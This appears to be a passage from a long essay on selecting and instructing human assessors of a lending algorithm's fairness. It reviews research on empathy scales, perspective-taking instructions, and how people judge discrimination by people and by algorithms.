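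Some evidence is more favorable to the scale. Sunahara and colleagues cite 2019 studies in which PT scores correlated at 0.20 with performance across four tasks. At that correlation, the five appointees would average about the 60th percentile. Konrath mentions that people's IRI scores agree to some extent with ratings by their siblings and friends, so respondents aren't just making up their answers. Konrath also cites research in which medical residents with low PT and empathic concern scores were more likely to report medical errors later. But the residents were reporting their own errors, so those who reported more may have been more honest rather than more careless.

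The tasks are also narrow. Reading a stranger's eyes is not much like working out what a refused borrower would complain about, so the scale might still predict skill at that even if it fails to predict skill at reading eyes. But the manager would still have no evidence in favour of the scale, and anyone who wants to select staff with it should have to show that it works.

One reason for the weak results is that the statements are mostly about trying, and someone can try hard to see every side of a disagreement and still misunderstand them all. Another reason, which Sunahara and colleagues take from research on emotion, is that people answer general questions about themselves based on what they believe they are like, without recalling particular occasions. A volunteer who thinks of himself as open-minded will probably say he is, even if he wasn't in last week's meeting.

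The wording may also matter less for assessors than for other people. Eckerd College's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index*, a short description from the college where Davis worked, describes the subscale as measuring a reported tendency to adopt others' point of view *spontaneously* in everyday life. An assessor doesn't need to do this spontaneously, because imagining the applicant's view is her job.

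Davis did consider tests of ability. One from 1947 asked people to estimate how groups such as factory workers would rank waltzes, polkas and other kinds of music. Davis objected that it probably measured general knowledge rather than skill at perspective-taking. But measuring knowledge seems like an advantage when choosing assessors, because someone who already knows how people on low incomes borrow and repay has less to imagine.

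### What a cut-off would do

The IRI has no official pass mark. Konrath says it should be used to place people along a range, not to sort them into "high empathy" and "low empathy". Yet in the same paper Konrath suggests using it to screen applicants to medical school, because averages are available for comparison. These recommendations are hard to reconcile, since a school can use an average to see that an applicant's score is unusual, but not to decide which score is too low for a doctor.

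Any pass mark would also affect groups differently. In Davis's sample women averaged 17.96 on the PT scale and men 16.78, a small gap and the smallest on any of the four subscales. But if scores follow a bell curve with the spread Konrath gives for students, a pass mark of 20 would admit about 37% of women and 28% of men. The lender's method of choosing assessors would then create a disparity of its own, and the lender could hardly defend it by saying that the scores predict good judgment.

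Autistic volunteers might have a stronger complaint. The review *Empathy Measurement in Autistic and Non-autistic Adults* warns of an "alarming tendency" to characterise vulnerable groups with empathy measures that researchers haven't sufficiently validated. An autistic employee who answers the questionnaire candidly could lose a place on the panel because of a score that may be a poor predictor of what she would notice in the lender's records.

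### Whether high scorers care more about injustice

The manager may care less about mind-reading than about finding people who will be bothered when someone else is wronged. The evidence for this purpose is better. In *Empathy and motivation for justice*, Decety and Yoder (2016) studied 265 people and found that those with more cognitive empathy and more empathic concern were more sensitive to injustice done to others and more likely to endorse moral rules. Emotional empathy, or sharing other people's feelings, made no such difference.

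Psychologists call this kind of concern justice sensitivity, and *The fairness of human resource management practices* describes four forms of it. In the loan case, a victim-sensitive person gets angry when a lender unfairly refuses her. An observer-sensitive person is outraged when she sees it happen to someone else. Beneficiary sensitivity is guilt about gaining from the unfairness, such as by getting a cheaper loan, and perpetrator sensitivity is guilt about having caused it. An assessor who is sensitive only as a victim might not be much use to applicants.

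*Justice Sensitivity*, which developed scales for three of these forms, reports a result similar to Decety and Yoder's in its abstract. Role-taking, which is closely related to perspective-taking, correlated more strongly with observer and perpetrator sensitivity than with victim sensitivity.

So a high PT score may be a rough sign that someone cares about injustice to others, but a manager who wants to know that would do better to ask about it directly. Nicolai, Hiemisch and Kleemann (2026) measured both traits in 327 people for *…And justice for all*, a study of environmental behaviour. People who were more sensitive to injustice against others did more for the environment, while none of the three kinds of empathy, including cognitive empathy, had a significant relationship with it. Environmental behaviour is different from auditing, though, and both traits are self-reported, so someone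 who wants to look like a good person can exaggerate on either questionnaire.

A panel of very sensitive assessors would probably miss fewer unfair refusals, but it might also condemn a model whose refusals were justified.

*When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment linking PT scores to real choices about small sums of money. The 652 participants chose one of three ways to divide 96 points among four people. The most selfish option gave the chooser 30 points and the poorest member of the group 6, while the most generous gave the chooser 24 and the poorest member 12. Choosing the most generous option over the most selfish cost the chooser six points, or €0.18.

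Among people with high PT scores, those who took longer to decide were slightly less generous. Among people with low scores, those who took longer tended to be more generous, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Scores on a test of reflective thinking showed no comparable pattern. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues suggest that high scorers see the effect on others straight away, so further thought draws their attention to what they will give up by being generous. They add that people may also be slow because a choice is difficult.

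If that explanation is right, the PT scale measures something about how people make decisions that affect others. But it still gives the manager little help, because an assessor doesn't pay for her verdict with her own money, and the game had no right answer.

### Scales for particular jobs

Another response is to write a better questionnaire. *EmpathiSEr* (Gunatilake, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) presents two for software engineers. EmpathiSEr-P is about empathy towards colleagues, and EmpathiSEr-U is about empathy towards the software's users. Both cover understanding others, sharing their feelings and responding to them. The researchers tried out draft statements on 186 people, then revised them using expert feedback, interviews with practitioners and a larger survey.

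Their main reason was that engineers had trouble relating general questionnaires to their work. The IRI includes statements about characters in novels and going to pieces in an emergency. Another common questionnaire, the Empathy Quotient, includes one about enjoying cutting up worms as a child. If people can't connect a statement to anything they do, their answers may not reveal much about how they treat users. Medicine already has its own questionnaire for the same reason, with statements about doctors and patients.

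This is a good argument against giving engineers the whole IRI, but a weaker one against giving them only the PT scale. The IRI statements that Gunatilake and colleagues quote come from the fantasy and personal distress subscales. The PT statements are about disagreements, criticism and being upset with someone, which are common enough in software teams.

EmpathiSEr-U is also limited for this purpose because it asks about users. The user of a loan model is often the loan officer who reads its scores, while the applicant may never see the software. An engineer could score very well by caring about loan officers and never think about the applicants they refuse. A questionnaire for fairness assessors would have to ask about the people affected by the decisions, and it would still depend on what assessors say about themselves. Gunatilake and colleagues describe their scales as measures of self-reported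 empathy at work, not as exhaustive measures of how empathetic someone is.

### A lasting trait and a temporary state

All these questionnaires measure perspective-taking as a trait, a tendency that persists across months and situations. An instruction to imagine the applicant's view is meant to produce a state, which may last no longer than the task. A person with a low PT score can therefore follow the instruction conscientiously, and a high score doesn't prevent someone from skimming files when they are tired at the end of the week.

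Researchers can separate lasting traits from temporary states by measuring the same people more than once and seeing which differences persist. The developers of the justice sensitivity scales did this and found that about 61% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between people, while about 33% reflected the particular occasion. Scores on a trait questionnaire therefore also depend a good deal on how people feel that day.

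Traits can also affect how people respond to an instruction. *The Neuroscience of Justice Sensitivity* (2017), a University of Chicago dissertation, reports six studies in which participants rated moral scenarios written in either the second person ("you") or the third person, and then played a game about dividing money. In the first study, people who were more sensitive to injustice against themselves were more willing to accept the proposed divisions after reading the second-person version than the third-person one. Reporting only the average effect of the wording could hide a difference like this.

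This means the PT scale can't show the lender whether assessors followed the instruction. Konrath says the IRI is unsuitable for measuring people's immediate responses to someone's situation. Asking the assessors to write down what they imagined would be more useful.

### What the lender can use the scores for

The lender can reasonably use PT scores to describe its panel. It might report that its assessors averaged 23 out of 28, compared with about 18.6 among American adults online. Readers would learn that the assessors see themselves as unusually open to other views, and could wonder whether volunteers overlook things that a less self-selected group would raise.

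The scores can also help test whether verdicts depend on the trait. Every assessor would fill in the scale before receiving any instruction, so that the instruction couldn't influence the answers. An analyst would then check whether assessors' conclusions about the same model varied with their scores, and should use the full range of scores rather than splitting people into two groups. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 780 participants, so this test is suited to a research study rather than a panel of five.

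The scale is less suitable for certifying assessors. A certificate showing a perspective-taking score of 25 would suggest to applicants that the assessor understands them, but the score only reflects her own report that she tries to. Candidates for a paid assessor position would also have a reason to exaggerate, and they could easily do so when rating the seven statements.

The scale also can't prove that training worked. Konrath recommends giving the IRI before and after a course, and cites a study in which medical students' PT scores rose after a humanities course. PT scores seem to change more easily than scores on the other subscales, so the students may have developed a new habit. But people who have just been taught the value of other people's perspectives know which answers the organisers want, so their scores could rise even if their habits haven't changed.

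Scores can rise even if the course does nothing. Suppose the lender trains its lowest scorers, including one who scored 12. With a student average of about 17 and Davis's retest correlation of 0.61, people who score 12 will average about 14 the next time, because some of them scored lower than they usually would the first time. A comparison group that skipped the course would reveal this, but the trained group could still score higher by giving the answers they had learned. To get around that, the lender would have to ask both groups to predict what refused applicants will say, and then ask the applicants.

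## Giving the instruction: what it does to judgments of discrimination

The lender has to tell its assessors what to imagine, and psychologists have a fairly standard procedure for this. A participant looks at a photograph of a stranger or reads about a case, and the experimenter briefly instructs them to take that person's perspective. The participant writes for a few minutes about the person's day or situation, then judges, for example, how well a stereotype fits the person's group or whether an employer discriminated. In the loan case, an assessor might read a refused applicant's file, write for five minutes about the applicant's week, and then judge the model.

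The instruction's apparent effect depends on what the comparison group did. Some experimenters let that group write the essay however they like. Others tell them to suppress their stereotypes, or to stay objective and stick to the facts. Only the comparison with people given no instruction shows how perspective-taking changes people's usual judgments. If perspective-takers see more discrimination than people told to be objective, the instruction to imagine may have raised their ratings, or the instruction to be objective may have lowered the other group's.

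### Stereotypes of an elderly man

The best-known experiments of this kind are by Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000), in *Perspective-taking*. They first showed 37 undergraduates a photograph of an old man sitting near a newspaper stand, and gave them about five minutes to write about a typical day in his life. A third of the students got no further instruction. Another third read that stereotypes influence people's impressions and that they should actively avoid them. The rest had to imagine the day "as if you were that person, looking at the world through his eyes".

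Two raters, who didn't know which instruction each student had received, scored the essays from 1 to 9 for how stereotypical and how positive they were. After 15 minutes of arithmetic, the students took a word-recognition test, in which they pressed a key to show whether each string of letters was an English word. Five of the words, such as "lonely" and "stubborn", fitted the stereotype of old men. Another five, such as "jumpy" and "envious", were negative but didn't fit it. People recognise a word faster when its meaning is already active in their mind, so a quick response to "lonely" is a sign that the stereotype is active. The students then wrote about a second old man without any new instruction.

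| | No instruction | Suppress stereotypes | Take his perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping in first essay (1–9) | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Positivity of first essay (1–9) | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Time to recognise stereotype words | 510 ms | 451 ms | 529 ms |
| Time to recognise other negative words | 515 ms | 523 ms | 516 ms |
| Stereotyping in second essay (1–9) | 6.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

Both instructions made the essays less stereotypical, but suppressing the stereotype also kept it active, because people have to keep checking for a thought in order to avoid it. Students who had suppressed the stereotype recognised stereotype words 72 milliseconds faster than other negative words, while perspective-takers showed no such speed-up.

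All but one of the students also wrote a third essay, about a young African American man. Nobody stereotyped him much, whatever their instruction, and students said afterwards that they had been careful not to. Perspective-takers still wrote about him more positively (7.0, against 6.1 with no instruction and 5.7 after suppression).

Galinsky and Moskowitz concluded that perspective-taking reduces stereotyping even on a task people can't consciously control. The word test only partly supports this. Perspective-takers were only 19 milliseconds slower on stereotype words than students given no instruction, and the significant difference was between students told to suppress the stereotype and everyone else. So suppression made the stereotype more active, but it isn't clear that perspective-taking made it less active than usual. Each condition had only 12 or 13 students.

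### How seeing oneself in someone might reduce stereotyping

Their explanation relies on self-other overlap, or seeing one's own traits in another person. It has five steps:

1. To imagine the old man's day, a student draws on her own experience, which makes her idea of herself more active.
2. People tend to use one category at a time to make sense of someone, so the student uses her idea of herself instead of the stereotype.
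3. She credits the man with some of her own traits, both good and bad.
4. She extends these traits to old people in general.
5. Because most people think fairly well of themselves, she also thinks better of the group.

They tested part of this on another 82 students, who rated themselves from 1 to 7 on 90 traits before writing the essay. Later, in what looked like a separate study, the students rated old people on the same traits. Five of the traits, including "weak" and "dull", were part of the stereotype of old people. Perspective-takers gave old people an average of 3.99 on these five, compared with 4.35 from suppressors and 4.53 from students with no instruction.

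The other 85 traits measured the overlap between how students rated themselves and how they rated old people. A student who rated herself 6 on a trait and old people 4 was two points away from them. The average distance was 1.66 points for perspective-takers, 1.86 for suppressors and 1.91 for students with no instruction. The distance was smaller for perspective-takers on negative traits as well as positive ones, so they probably weren't just being polite about old people.

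Overlap may also explain the drop in stereotyping. When the analysis held overlap constant, the differences in stereotyping between the three conditions were no longer statistically significant, and the p-value rose from below 0.04 to 0.15. (The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large if the instructions had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) But this result is only weak evidence that overlap caused the drop, because students gave both sets of ratings on the same questionnaire. Greater overlap may have reduced stereotyping, or something else may have changed both.

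Perspective-taking may also work by changing how people explain behaviour. Observers tend to attribute a person's behaviour to character, while the person is more aware of the circumstances. Galinsky and Moskowitz cite a 1975 experiment in which people who took someone's perspective gave more weight to circumstances when explaining that person's behaviour. An assessor who took an applicant's perspective might wonder whether he missed a payment because he had lost his job, instead of assuming he was careless.

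### Favouritism between arbitrary groups

The last of the three experiments used groups that nobody had a stereotype about. Forty students estimated how many dots were on a screen, and the computer told them all that they tended to overestimate. They then rated "overestimators" and "underestimators" on ten good qualities, such as honesty and kindness, which gave each group a total between 10 and 70. Before the ratings, ten students wrote about a day in the life of an underestimator. Others recalled a time when they had underestimated something, wrote about how the two groups were alike, or went straight to the ratings.

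| Task before the ratings | Own group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 42.8 | 10.0 |
| Recall underestimating something | 48.8 | 42.2 | 6.6 |
| Write about similarities | 45.6 | 41.2 | 4.4 |
| Write about an underestimator's day | 47.8 | 47.0 | 0.8 |

Perspective-taking almost closed the gap between students' ratings of their own group and the other group, and it worked better than thinking about similarities. Galinsky and Moskowitz attribute this to higher ratings of the other group, but perspective-takers also rated their own group lower. Compared with students who had no task, they rated the other group 4.2 points higher and their own group 5.0 points lower. Galinsky and Moskowitz's explanation better fits a second measure, which combined how flattering each trait was when applied to a group with how many members had it. On that measure, the other group's score rose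 from 2.7 to 5.6, while the score for the students' own group fell only from 7.2 to 6.1.

A later experiment with arbitrary groups, *Perspective Taking Reduces Intergroup Bias in Visual Representations of Faces*, found a more modest effect. Perspective-taking weakened but didn't eliminate the bias in how people pictured the two groups' faces.

### Acknowledging that discrimination exists

An assessor has to judge whether a decision wronged members of a group, which is different from thinking better of the group. *Perspective taking combats the denial of intergroup discrimination* (Todd, Bodenhausen and Galinsky, 2012) reports four experiments that come closer to that judgment. Participants who took the perspective of a Black or Latino person in one task were more likely than other participants to acknowledge, when later asked about discrimination in general, that it persists.

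In one experiment, people who took a White person's perspective acknowledged less discrimination than those who imagined being a member of a minority, so the effect didn't come simply from imagining someone else's perspective. In two others, perspective-takers also viewed affirmative action more favourably, and their greater recognition of discrimination statistically accounted for this. In the final experiment, perspective-takers associated themselves more closely with African Americans on a measure of automatic associations, which seemed to explain their greater sensitivity to discrimination.

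These participants judged society as a whole, but an assessor has to judge one model from one set of records, so an effect on memory may be more useful to her. In *Perspective Taking Undermines Stereotype Maintenance Processes* (Todd, Galinsky and Bodenhausen, 2012), 32 undergraduates saw a photograph of a young Black man called Robert and read 30 short descriptions of things he had done. Some were hostile, such as swearing at a sales clerk, and some were kind, such as giving up a seat on the subway. Students who had tried to stay objective later remembered more of the hostile acts than the kind ones, while those who had taken Robert's perspective remembered the two about equally.

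The perspective-takers remembered as many hostile acts as the objective students did, but more of the kind ones. If this carried over to loan files, an assessor might be less likely to overlook six years of rent paid on time. That would need a much larger test, though, and nobody in the experiment had to make a decision about Robert.

### Intent, harm and a court case

In *Pick your perspective*, Simon, Moss and O'Brien (2017) studied why Black and White Americans often disagree about whether a particular incident was discrimination. They suspected that White people look mainly for bad intentions, while Black people also consider harm.

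In the second study, 119 White and 105 Black Americans read an invented newspaper story about Terrence Washington, a Black 17-year-old. A shop cashier wrongly suspects Washington of stealing and holds him until the police arrive. In one version, the cashier talks about not letting "another one of them" get away with it, which makes the racial motive fairly plain. In the other, the cashier describes an honest mistake. The harm also varied between versions, with Washington's football team suspending him for either a quarter of one game or three whole games.

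Both groups saw more discrimination when the motive was clear, with an average of 6.28 against 5.21 on a scale from 0 to 8. Harm seemed to matter only to Black participants, whose average rose from 5.98 with the short suspension to 6.65 with the long one. White participants' average went from 5.38 to 4.98, a difference that could easily be chance. The rise among Black participants was itself borderline (p = 0.07). The evidence is stronger that the two groups responded differently to harm (p = 0.04).

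It isn't obvious which group judged better. The length of the suspension has no bearing on why the cashier stopped Washington, so a White participant could defend ignoring it. But the harm affects how badly the incident wronged him. Harm matters even more when there is no intention to find, as with a lending model.

In their next two studies, Simon and colleagues tested whether perspective-taking would change these judgments. Participants read a legal brief about Tyrone Williams, a Black accountant suing a bookkeeping firm that had turned him down. Black people made up 20% of the firm's applicants but 4% of its hires. An expert had found that several questions in the firm's hiring test were culturally biased and irrelevant to the job, and without them Williams would have scored high enough to be hired. He had been out of work for months and lost his home, and he was asking for $30,000.

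Participants then wrote about the case for four minutes. Half described what they would be thinking and feeling in Williams's situation. The other half tried to stay objective and wrote about the details of the case.

The third study had 147 White undergraduates. Those who took Williams's perspective saw more intent and harm, agreed more strongly that he should win, and awarded him more money. They also rated the case higher on discrimination, the study's main subject, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

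The fourth study repeated the experiment with 103 White and 95 Black adults recruited online. This time the brief named a White hiring manager, and Williams accused him of using the test to keep African Americans out. The averages below combine all participants.

| Judgment | Objective | Williams's perspective | Change among White participants | Change among Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
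| Intent (0–8) | 5.46 | 6.15 | Higher | None detected |
| Harm (0–8) | 5.31 | 6.31 | Higher | Higher, borderline |
| Discrimination (0–8) | 5.64 | 6.41 | Higher | None detected |
| Share of time out of work to compensate | 63% | 71% | Higher | None detected |
| Compensation | $23,009 | $28,444 | Higher | None detected |

The combined averages understate the effect on White participants. Calculated from the statistical tests, the rise in their discrimination ratings was about 1.4 points, while Black participants' ratings barely changed. That would bring the two groups roughly level. Simon and colleagues think Black participants were already seeing the case from Williams's perspective, so the instruction made little difference to them.

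Both studies compared perspective-taking only with an instruction to stay objective, so part of the difference may come from the objective instruction making White participants more sceptical. They may have taken "objective" as a reason to demand proof of intent. The instruction didn't have that effect on Black participants, who gave similar ratings either way. A third group with no instruction would have helped to separate the effects of the two instructions.

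### Whether the higher ratings were more accurate

A higher rating of discrimination is more accurate only if discrimination took place. That is a fairly safe assumption in the experiments on acknowledging discrimination in general, because there is plenty of evidence that discrimination persists. People who became readier to acknowledge it were probably becoming more accurate. But someone can be right that discrimination is common and still be poor at telling which lenders discriminate.

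The Williams case is harder to classify because it is fictional and the brief presents mostly his side. The facts about the test support a claim of disparate impact, since a rule that looked neutral shut out Black applicants for reasons unrelated to the job. Given those facts, participants who rated the discrimination higher may well have been right.

White participants perceived more intent after imagining how Williams felt when he lost his home, even though his feelings give no information about why the firm chose its test. They may have reread the hiring figures more carefully and drawn a reasonable inference, or their sympathy for Williams may have made the firm look worse. Sympathy could mislead an assessor of the loan model in the same way if she pictured a refused applicant's distress and concluded that the lender had meant to cause it.

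Experimenters could test whether the instruction improves judgment or just makes people more suspicious by including cases where nobody discriminated. Suppose an assessor reviews ten unfair models and ten fair ones. Before the instruction, she condemns five of the unfair models and two of the fair ones, so she gets 13 out of 20 right. After it, she condemns eight of the unfair models and five of the fair ones, and still gets 13 right. Experimenters who used only the unfair models would see her improve from five to eight but miss her three extra mistakes on the fair ones.

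The extra condemnations could still be worthwhile. If a wrongful refusal does far more damage than an unnecessary review of a fair model, the lender might prefer a suspicious assessor. But the lender would then be choosing which errors to tolerate, and should do so openly.

### How well the effects have held up

Later research suggests that perspective-taking improves attitudes to other groups, but by much less than the early experiments implied. Buonaiuto (2024), in *Do You See What I See?*, combined 147 studies with 21,841 participants. The average effect on attitudes and behaviour together was 0.19 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen perspective-taker would have a better attitude than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if perspective-taking had no effect.

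The drop in stereotypical ratings of old people in the 82-student experiment was about 0.6 standard deviations, three times as large. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.19 takes around 435 people per condition. The early experiments had between 10 and 30 per condition, and with groups that small, only a large observed effect is statistically significant. Their findings may still be true, but the effects they reported are probably too large.

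The average also combines results that differ in important ways. Buonaiuto found an effect of 0.19 on attitudes but only 0.09 on behaviour, which was too small to distinguish from zero. However, the two figures didn't differ reliably, and only 18 of the comparisons measured behaviour. In some studies, the instruction made people more hostile. In at least some experiments, people came to like the person they had imagined without changing their view of that person's ethnic group.

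The meta-analysis also raises a problem for the overlap explanation. Imagine-self instructions made people feel closer to the other group by 0.36 standard deviations but improved their attitudes and behaviour by only 0.07, which could be chance. If overlap with oneself reduced prejudice, the two should rise together. The closeness and attitude results come from different studies, so this isn't a direct test, but it suggests that people can see themselves in a group without judging it any better.

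Like the Williams studies, much of the research on empathic concern has the problem of using comparison groups that were told to stay objective. In McAuliffe and colleagues' pooled results, imagine-other instructions produced 0.68 standard deviations more concern than instructions to stay objective, but only 0.08 more than no instruction.

McAuliffe and colleagues also found signs that unfavourable results had gone unreported. Of 107 comparisons between imagine-other and objective instructions, 90 were statistically significant, more than studies of that size should have produced. Methods of correcting for this gave estimates of the difference from 0.05 to 0.67. They still thought a medium-sized difference likely, partly because a preregistered 2018 experiment with more than 150 people in each condition had found one. Its researchers had published their plan in advance, which makes it harder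 to pick out flattering results afterwards. On a scale from 1 to 7, concern averaged 5.67 with no instruction and 5.07 among people trying to stay objective. Neither imagine instruction reliably raised concern above the level with no instruction.

None of this directly tests judgments of discrimination. The six experiments by Todd, Simon and their colleagues are better evidence on those, and the Williams result held up in a second sample with a different kind of participant, which is encouraging. But six experiments from two teams are not many, and the main result was borderline in one of them. A lender should expect the instruction to make some difference to some assessors, particularly those who wouldn't otherwise think about the applicant's side, but shouldn't count on a difference as large as 1.4 points.

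### Which instruction suits an assessor

The lender still has to choose between imagine-self and imagine-other. In the classic comparison, by Batson, Early and Salvarani (1997), undergraduates listened to what they believed was a radio interview with a young woman in serious need. A third of them tried to stay objective, a third imagined how she felt (imagine-other), and a third imagined how they would feel in her situation (imagine-self). Both kinds of imagining produced more empathy than staying objective, but imagine-self also produced personal distress.

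Empathy for the woman tends to make people want to help her, while distress tends to make them want to feel better themselves. A distressed assessor might hurry through an upsetting file, or condemn the model because doing so is a relief. The case against imagine-self is this added distress, since it didn't produce less empathy than imagine-other in this small experiment, which had about 20 people in each group. In McAuliffe and colleagues' figures, empathy was 0.84 standard deviations higher with imagine-self than with staying objective, compared with 0.55 for imagine-other.

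In Buonaiuto's figures, too, imagine-other had a clearly larger effect on attitudes and behaviour than imagine-self (0.07), whether people imagined an individual (0.24) or a group (0.39). The individual and group effects didn't differ reliably.

The imagine-other instruction therefore seems better for an assessor. It directs her to the applicant's savings, job and family instead of her own, and it is less likely to upset her. However, participants in the Williams studies wrote about how they themselves would feel, so the most direct evidence of changed discrimination judgments comes from an imagine-self instruction. But the lender wants sound judgments, and an instruction that changes judgments more doesn't necessarily make them sounder.

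The lender should also change the standard wording. Both of Batson's imagine instructions include "Try not to concern yourself with attending to all of the information presented," which makes sense for students listening to a sad interview but is bad advice for someone auditing a model. A better instruction would be: "Imagine how this applicant, who would have repaid the loan and can't prove it, experiences the refusal and the month after it. Write down what happens to her. Then go back to the full error rates and the lender's reasons before you decide."

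Writing seems worth keeping. Studies that used writing tasks had an average effect of 0.34 on attitudes and behaviour, compared with 0.22 for reading a story and roughly zero for controlling a computer avatar. The difference between writing and reading wasn't reliable, however. An essay also records what the assessor imagined, so other people can examine it.

She should also write down a provisional verdict before the exercise, so that if she changes it afterwards, she can explain why. She might have noticed that the refusal letter gave no reason, or that the applicant could lose her job after a month without a car. A colleague can check these considerations against the records. If she can only report feeling worse about the refusal, she doesn't yet have a good reason to change her verdict.

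## What happens when the discriminator is an algorithm

In the discrimination experiments described so far, participants had a person to blame, such as the hiring manager whom Tyrone Williams accused of keeping African Americans out. Someone assessing a lending model has to judge a system that has no opinion of anyone. People react differently to discrimination by an algorithm even without being asked to imagine the victim's view, so asking them to imagine it may also have a different effect.

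### Less outrage, because there is no obvious motive

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies on discrimination against women in hiring. Participants included online samples, a roughly representative sample and a group of tech workers. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable.

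The main reason was that participants were less inclined to attribute prejudiced motives to an algorithm. They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did, so they weren't just being lenient towards machines. They were more outraged by a biased algorithm if it was built by male programmers at a company known for sexist practices, presumably because they then had someone to suspect of prejudice.

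Many people also expect algorithms to be fair. In an earlier manuscript, Bigman and colleagues analysed a 2017 Pew survey in which 2,090 US adults read about a program that would score job applicants without human involvement. About three-quarters said they wouldn't apply for a job that used it, but fewer than 2% of them gave bias or unfairness as a reason. Of those who would apply, 43% said the program would be fairer or less biased. Attitudes may well have changed since then.

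People may be right to be less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. If prejudice makes discrimination worse, a biased model is less bad than a bigoted loan officer who refuses the same people. But the applicants still go without the loan, and they may have been wronged even though nobody meant to wrong them.

An assessor who thinks of discrimination mainly as a matter of intent, as many White participants in the earlier experiments seemed to, won't find any in the lender's model, because a statistical model has no intent. If she clears the model for that reason, she still won't know whether its refusals are justified. She would do better to look for intent among the people who built and use the model, by asking who chose postcode as an input, whether anyone at the lender saw the wrongful denial rates, and what they did next.

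The effect of perspective-taking on judgments of algorithms is hard to predict, because White participants who imagined Williams's situation perceived both more harm and more intent. If the instruction works mainly by making people suspect a motive, it may do little when the decision-maker is software. But it could be more useful for judging algorithms than for judging people if its main effect is to make the harm vivid, since assessors looking for intent tend to neglect harm.

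### How the explanation changes the reaction

In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) studied how people respond when an algorithm discriminates against their own group. In four experiments, women or African Americans read about an algorithm that either disadvantaged or favoured people like them. In the simplest experiment, 191 women rated a technology company, on average, 2.53 out of 7 if its recruiting algorithm had discriminated against women and 3.55 if it had favoured them.

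The other three experiments also varied whether participants learned how the bias had arisen. The ratings below come from participants whose own group the algorithm had disadvantaged. They rated the organisation from 1 to 7, except in the hospital row, which shows their willingness to recommend the hospital.

| Participants | Organisation and use | Source of the bias | Told the source | Not told |
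|---|---|---|---|---|
| 366 African Americans | Hospital chain, recognising doctors' faces | Unrepresentative training data | 3.24 | 4.04 |
| 380 African Americans | Car insurer, setting premiums | A proxy for group membership | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| 422 women | University, offering online courses | Statistical facts about the group | 4.66 | 4.11 |

Learning about unrepresentative data or proxies made people more negative, while learning about a statistical rule made them less negative. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti think people object most when an algorithm seems to sort people as a prejudiced human would. Statistics about a group look more objective, even if the resulting decisions are just as bad for its members. The three rows aren't comparable, because overpaying for car insurance is a different kind of problem from missing an advertisement for a course.

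The researchers also analysed 2,244 complaints about algorithms, software or computers that older Americans had sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Complaints that mentioned bias or unfairness contained somewhat more negative language. This evidence is much weaker, because the search for words containing "fair" would also pick up complaints that cite the Fair Credit Reporting Act. To detect stereotyping, the researchers counted words such as "grandchild" and "cottage", which a retired customer might use for ordinary reasons.

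None of this contradicts the finding of reduced outrage, because Sarial-Abi and Giannetti did not compare an algorithm with a human discriminator. Both sets of results suggest that the more discrimination resembles human prejudice, the more strongly people react to it.

This means an applicant's anger depends partly on what the lender tells her. Suppose the model refuses a woman because people in her postcode have defaulted more often. If the refusal letter mentions her postcode, she may be furious. If it mentions "historical repayment statistics", she may not mind, although the lender has refused her for the same reason. An assessor who measures unfairness by how angry she imagines the applicant to be could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model, depending on the letter's wording.

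### A good result outweighs knowledge of bias

People also judge an algorithm by what it does for them, which is called the outcome favourability effect. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared this effect with the effect of knowing about group bias. They recruited 579 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers read about an algorithm that would decide who received a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks.

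Half the participants saw a table in which the algorithm's error rate was nearly the same for every group, between 6.2% and 6.5%. The other half saw error rates of 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and rates ranging from 0.7% for White workers to 14.1% for workers in the "other" racial category. Participants had to pass a quiz on this information before going on. The researchers then told each participant that the algorithm had passed or failed them, but the result was actually chosen at random.

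Participants who failed rated the process 1.03 points less fair on a seven-point scale than those who passed. Seeing the biased table lowered ratings by only 0.40 points. So a worker who passed a heavily biased test would, on average, rate it fairer than a worker who failed an unbiased one.

Some of this may be reasonable, because a worker who is confident that she deserved to pass can treat her failure as evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes. But participants who had expected to fail also rated the process lower when they failed, so surprise can't be the whole explanation.

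The comparison also depends on how the researchers presented the bias. They gave overall error rates without saying which errors the algorithm made. A woman who saw the 10.7% error rate couldn't tell whether the algorithm was failing good workers or passing bad ones. She might have been more bothered by a table of wrongful denial rates.

The effect of the bias also depended on who had built the algorithm. Based on the researchers' statistical model, the biased table lowered ratings by about a point if an outside company had built the algorithm, and by almost nothing if the organisation's own staff had. Wang and colleagues suggest that people assumed an in-house team had good reasons for the uneven error rates. An assessor who works for the lender might easily make the same generous assumption.

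The assessor isn't applying for a loan, so she has no result of her own, but the applicant she imagines does. If an imagined refusal affects her as a real one would, she will rate the model lower whether or not it is biased. She can check for this by also imagining an approved applicant and seeing whether her opinion of the model changes.

### Women and men judging a lending algorithm

*How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings of Algorithmic Decision Making* (Utz, 2024) tested whether women object more than men to an algorithm that favours men in loan applications, as they would if people judged fairness purely by their own interests. It didn't find this difference. In the first experiment, 594 people read about an algorithm that was unbiased, favoured men or favoured married people, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it "disadvantages certain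 groups".

Women and men rated the algorithm that favoured men as similarly discriminatory (5.06 and 5.20), but women rated the unbiased one as more discriminatory than men did (5.00 against 4.49). A second experiment, with 394 men and women and a larger bias, produced much the same pattern. Women again rated the unbiased algorithm as more discriminatory (4.65 against 4.20), although the overall pattern was statistically significant only among participants who had understood the figures.

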